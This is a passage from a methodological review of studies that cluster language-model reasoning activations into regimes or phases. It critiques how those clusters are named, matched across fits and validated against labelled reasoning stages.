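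Separability doesn't show that phases are discrete either. Points spread evenly along a line are perfectly separable into a left half and a right half. A better test would be to train a classifier on the full activations to recognise two phases, then follow its score through new answers. If the phases were discrete, most scores would be near one of two values, and the score would jump from one to the other within a sentence or two. If reasoning changed continuously, many scores would lie in between. Each answer has to be plotted separately, because averaging across answers would smooth out the jumps.

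### Which regimes hold which stages

Harrasse and colleagues defined a set of reasoning stages by hand and had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assign one to every sentence of the GSM8K answers. They then calculated how each stage's sentences were distributed over the regimes. These are the regimes in which three of the stages were concentrated:

| Stage | Llama-8B | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
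| Managing uncertainty | R1 | R1 | R0 |
| Self-checking | R1 | R1 | R4 |
| Giving the final answer | R0 | R3 | R2 |

The label R1 appears for both Llama-8B and Qwen-1.5B by coincidence, because the fits were separate. Specialisation was sharpest in Qwen-1.5B, where R1 held 78% of the uncertainty sentences and 68% of the self-checking ones. Planning and problem setup sentences were spread over several regimes in all three models.

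We can't interpret the 78% without knowing how common R1 is. If R1 covers 20% of all sentences, uncertainty sentences are almost four times as likely as average to be in it. If it covers 70%, they are only slightly more likely than average to be in it.

R1 can contain 78% of the sentences that manage uncertainty and still consist mostly of other sentences. For example, if 5% of all sentences manage uncertainty, 10% are self-checks, and R1 covers 30%, then only 13% of R1's sentences manage uncertainty and 23% are self-checks. Almost two thirds of this "self-monitoring regime" would be neither. Before naming a regime after a stage, researchers need to know what share of the regime's sentences belong to the stage, as well as what share of the stage's sentences fall in the regime.

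Harrasse and colleagues suggest that self-monitoring has two regimes in Qwen-14B because larger models develop more specialised machinery for it. But Llama-8B is more than five times the size of Qwen-1.5B and has a single regime for both stages. A simpler explanation is that the Qwen-14B fits used more regimes. On GSM8K, the reported effective number of states averaged 6.6 for the reasoning version of Qwen-14B, compared with 4.8 for Qwen-1.5B and 4.4 for Llama-8B. Fitting all three models with the same K would test this.

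### Why the two studies may differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Suppose there are five equally common regimes and seven stages. One stage makes up 5% of the sentences, and 78% of that stage's sentences fall in one regime. If the other six stages are all distributed across regimes in the same way, the NMI for the whole table is only 0.02. That is about five times Gupta and Kumar's maximum, but it would look like a failure if it appeared in their results. Harrasse and colleagues could compute an NMI from the counts they already have.

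The designs also differ in almost every other respect:

| | Gupta and Kumar | Harrasse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | MATH | GSM8K |
| Layer (Llama-8B) | 16 | 22 or 31 |
| Projection | PCA | CEBRA |
| Result reported | NMI of regimes with phases | Share of each stage in each regime |

The choice of problems may matter most. Harrasse and colleagues limited the stage analysis to GSM8K "without loss of generality" because they had found similar regimes on other benchmarks. But MATH-500, whose problems come from MATH, matched least well.

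CEBRA may also make the regimes match the stages better than PCA does simply because its vectors encode a sentence's position in the answer. Its training pushes apart the vectors of sentences that are far apart. Final answers always come at the end and self-checks probably come late, so even regimes based only on position would seem to specialise in them.

This effect can be larger than one might expect. Suppose an answer has two phases, with 80% of the first phase's sentences in the first half and 80% of the second phase's in the second half. If the regimes are simply the two halves, their NMI with the phases is 0.28. Yet every sentence in a given half has the same regime, so the regime adds no information about the phase once we know the sentence's position. Harrasse and colleagues could check for this by recalculating their table separately for the sentences in each tenth of an answer.

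The unit of text is another possible cause. Harrasse and colleagues represent each sentence by its last token because they consider single tokens too fine-grained to reflect a mode of reasoning. Averaging all the tokens in a sentence gave them less distinct regimes and worse predictions. The last token is usually a punctuation mark, so the type of token hardly varies in their data. If Gupta and Kumar followed individual tokens, as their test of token types suggests, their data contained much more syntactic variation, which their regimes could reflect.

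The labels may also be wrong. Harrasse and colleagues don't report checking Qwen's labels against human ones. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a different model's labels with those the researchers had assigned blind to 152 sentences. The model's precision was 0.91 for concluding or answering, 0.78 for solving and 0.73 for reading the environment, but only 0.32 for "meta-checking", the category closest to self-monitoring. About two thirds of the sentences it labelled as checks were something else.

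Since the two studies share a model, one could find the cause by running both projections on the same answers, at the same layer, with the same unit and phase labels. If CEBRA matched the phases and PCA didn't, even after controlling for position, the projection would be the cause.

### Names chosen by reading the clusters

The usual way to name a cluster is to read some of its members and summarise them. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this for five k-means clusters of reasoning steps from each of three small language models. These are their names for Llama's answers to SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations:

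| Cluster | Name | What its steps do | Order in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Option Analysis | Set out the situation before weighing the choices | 1 |
| 1 | Problem Framing | Extract key facts, define the question and options | 2 |
| 4 | Answer Synthesis | Compare each option with the context | 3 |
| 0 | Scenario Description | Summarise the characters, actions and setting | 4 |
| 2 | Detailed Option Evaluation | Combine the reasoning into a conclusion | 5 |

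Several names don't fit their clusters. The cluster named Answer Synthesis compares options and comes third, while the one named Detailed Option Evaluation draws the conclusion and comes last. Swapping these two names would fix both, so the labels may simply have been mixed up. The mismatch affects the typical path that Yu and colleagues describe, which goes from scenario description to option evaluation to answer synthesis. In their table, those clusters come fourth, fifth and third.

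The evidence given for the names is each cluster's average position in the answer, but the features already reflect position. Each step's features are the 64 largest eigenvalues of a sum of matrices, one computed from that step's token vectors and one from those of each earlier step. Adding another matrix of this kind never lowers an eigenvalue, so the features never decrease as the answer goes on. If every step contributed the same matrix, k-means would still divide the answers into early, middle and late steps, and the transitions between clusters would look just as orderly. Using only the current step's matrix would be a fairer test.

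Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, used the same kind of cumulative features with K = 7. They ran k-means with a single random seed and ten starts, which protects against poor local optima but doesn't show whether other clusterings fit almost as well. They fitted the clusters separately for each data set and model, and described a "broadly consistent functional taxonomy" of setup, factual retrieval and final synthesis.

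Clusters that share a name don't behave alike, and a name such as "final" may describe only where the clusters occur. Wei and colleagues measured the "energy" of each step, which is how much the similarities between its tokens change from one layer to the next. The final cluster often had the highest energy in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, but the lowest in Phi-4-mini. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since mathematical answers may need little work at the end. But their main examples are Phi on mathematics, Gemma on questions that combine several facts, and Llama on commonsense questions, so the model and the task changed together.

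Wei and colleagues rejected a different measure, which would have compared clusters across layers, partly because they considered matching the clusters "computationally prohibitive at scale". Matching seven clusters would have taken little compute, since there are only 5,040 possible pairings.

### Numbers and names fixed in advance

Okcu and colleagues had the language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door, reasoning before each move. They averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence and sorted a sample of 25,000 sentences into 12 k-means clusters. The NMI between these clusters and separately generated labels for what each sentence does was 0.131. With more clusters than categories, the score would be below 1 even if each cluster contained only one category (about 0.72 for twelve equal clusters and four equal categories), but 0.131 is still low. They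 therefore referred to the clusters by number (such as C10) during the analysis and described them only afterwards.

They also tried HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense groups and can leave points unassigned. It left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned. This modestly supports Gupta and Kumar's view that activations don't fall into clear groups, though density is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

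Okcu and colleagues referred to their clusters by number, which helped them avoid a misleading name. Four clusters, including C10, were unusually common at sentences where the model changed its preferred move, both when it changed from a bad move to a good one and when it changed from a good move to a bad one. Someone who had looked only at the changes from bad to good might have named these clusters "error correction".

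Another approach is to choose the names before fitting. Abbas's *Reasoning as a Dynamical System* uses an SLDS with three modes called Normal, Insight and Backtrack. Its input is a process reward model's score for the quality of each reasoning step, not activations. If each mode also has a different expected change in score fixed in advance, such as a rise for Insight, the modes can't swap index numbers.

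Abbas judged the monitor by how well it predicts whether the answer is correct. On GSM8K, its AUC was 0.850 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), comparable to strong alternatives, and its calibration error was 0.111, about a third of theirs. These results are useful for a monitor, but they don't show that the modes' names are accurate, since renaming the modes would not change them. Showing that steps labeled "Insight" contain insights would require reading those steps.

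### How a name outlives its partition

A regime's name describes its members in one fit, but researchers often keep using it after refitting. Matching regimes between fits keeps each name with the corresponding regime when the numbering changes, but the name can still become wrong if the regime's members change.

Suppose a regime has 100 sentences, 70 of which are checks, and a researcher calls it "checking". Refitting the model with one fewer regime merges it with a regime of 90 arithmetic sentences. Hungarian matching pairs the merged regime with the old checking regime, which supplied more of its sentences. The merged regime therefore keeps the name "checking", although only 37% of its sentences are checks. Carson and Reisizadeh's label "failure loops" could become inaccurate in the same way.

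The remedy is to store each name with the fit it came from and test it again after every refit. The test should use answers that played no part in choosing the name:

1. Fit the regimes on one set of problems, read some members of each regime, and write down a name with a short definition.
2. Keep the fit fixed and apply it to new problems.
3. Mix sentences from the regime with sentences from other regimes at similar positions in the answers.
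4. Ask people who can't see the regimes which sentences meet the definition.

When 70% of 100 sentences from the regime meet the definition, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. If 65% of the comparison sentences also meet it, the name describes a part of the answer rather than the regime.

Okcu and colleagues show that matching by position can change a result considerably. They repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning and forced it to choose a move, and they defined commitment as the point after which the choice no longer changed. Cluster C5 contained 15.1% of the sentences at which the model committed, and C10 contained 14.0%. At matched positions in the same reasoning, C5 was almost as common (13.5% of sentences) but C10 was much less common (5.9%), so C10 is the cluster linked to commitment.

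The control also changed the results for the labelled categories. After commitment, the share of sentences spent reading the environment fell from 68% to 29%, while the share spent solving rose from 25% to 45% and the share spent concluding or answering rose from 1% to 12%. The control placed the commitment point at a position taken from other answers of similar length. It showed that ordinary progress through the reasoning could account for the rise in concluding or answering, but not for the other two changes.

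Human labels can also be built into the model. In *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations*, Gili, Nistala and colleagues (2026) fitted a switching model to conversations between engineering students. They tied its states to human judgements of whether a student was reasoning about causes, then tested the model on new students and on a new problem. Because the labels define each state, the names can't shift as they can in an unsupervised fit. But such a model can detect only phases that people have already defined, so it can't show whether a network's reasoning divides in some other way.
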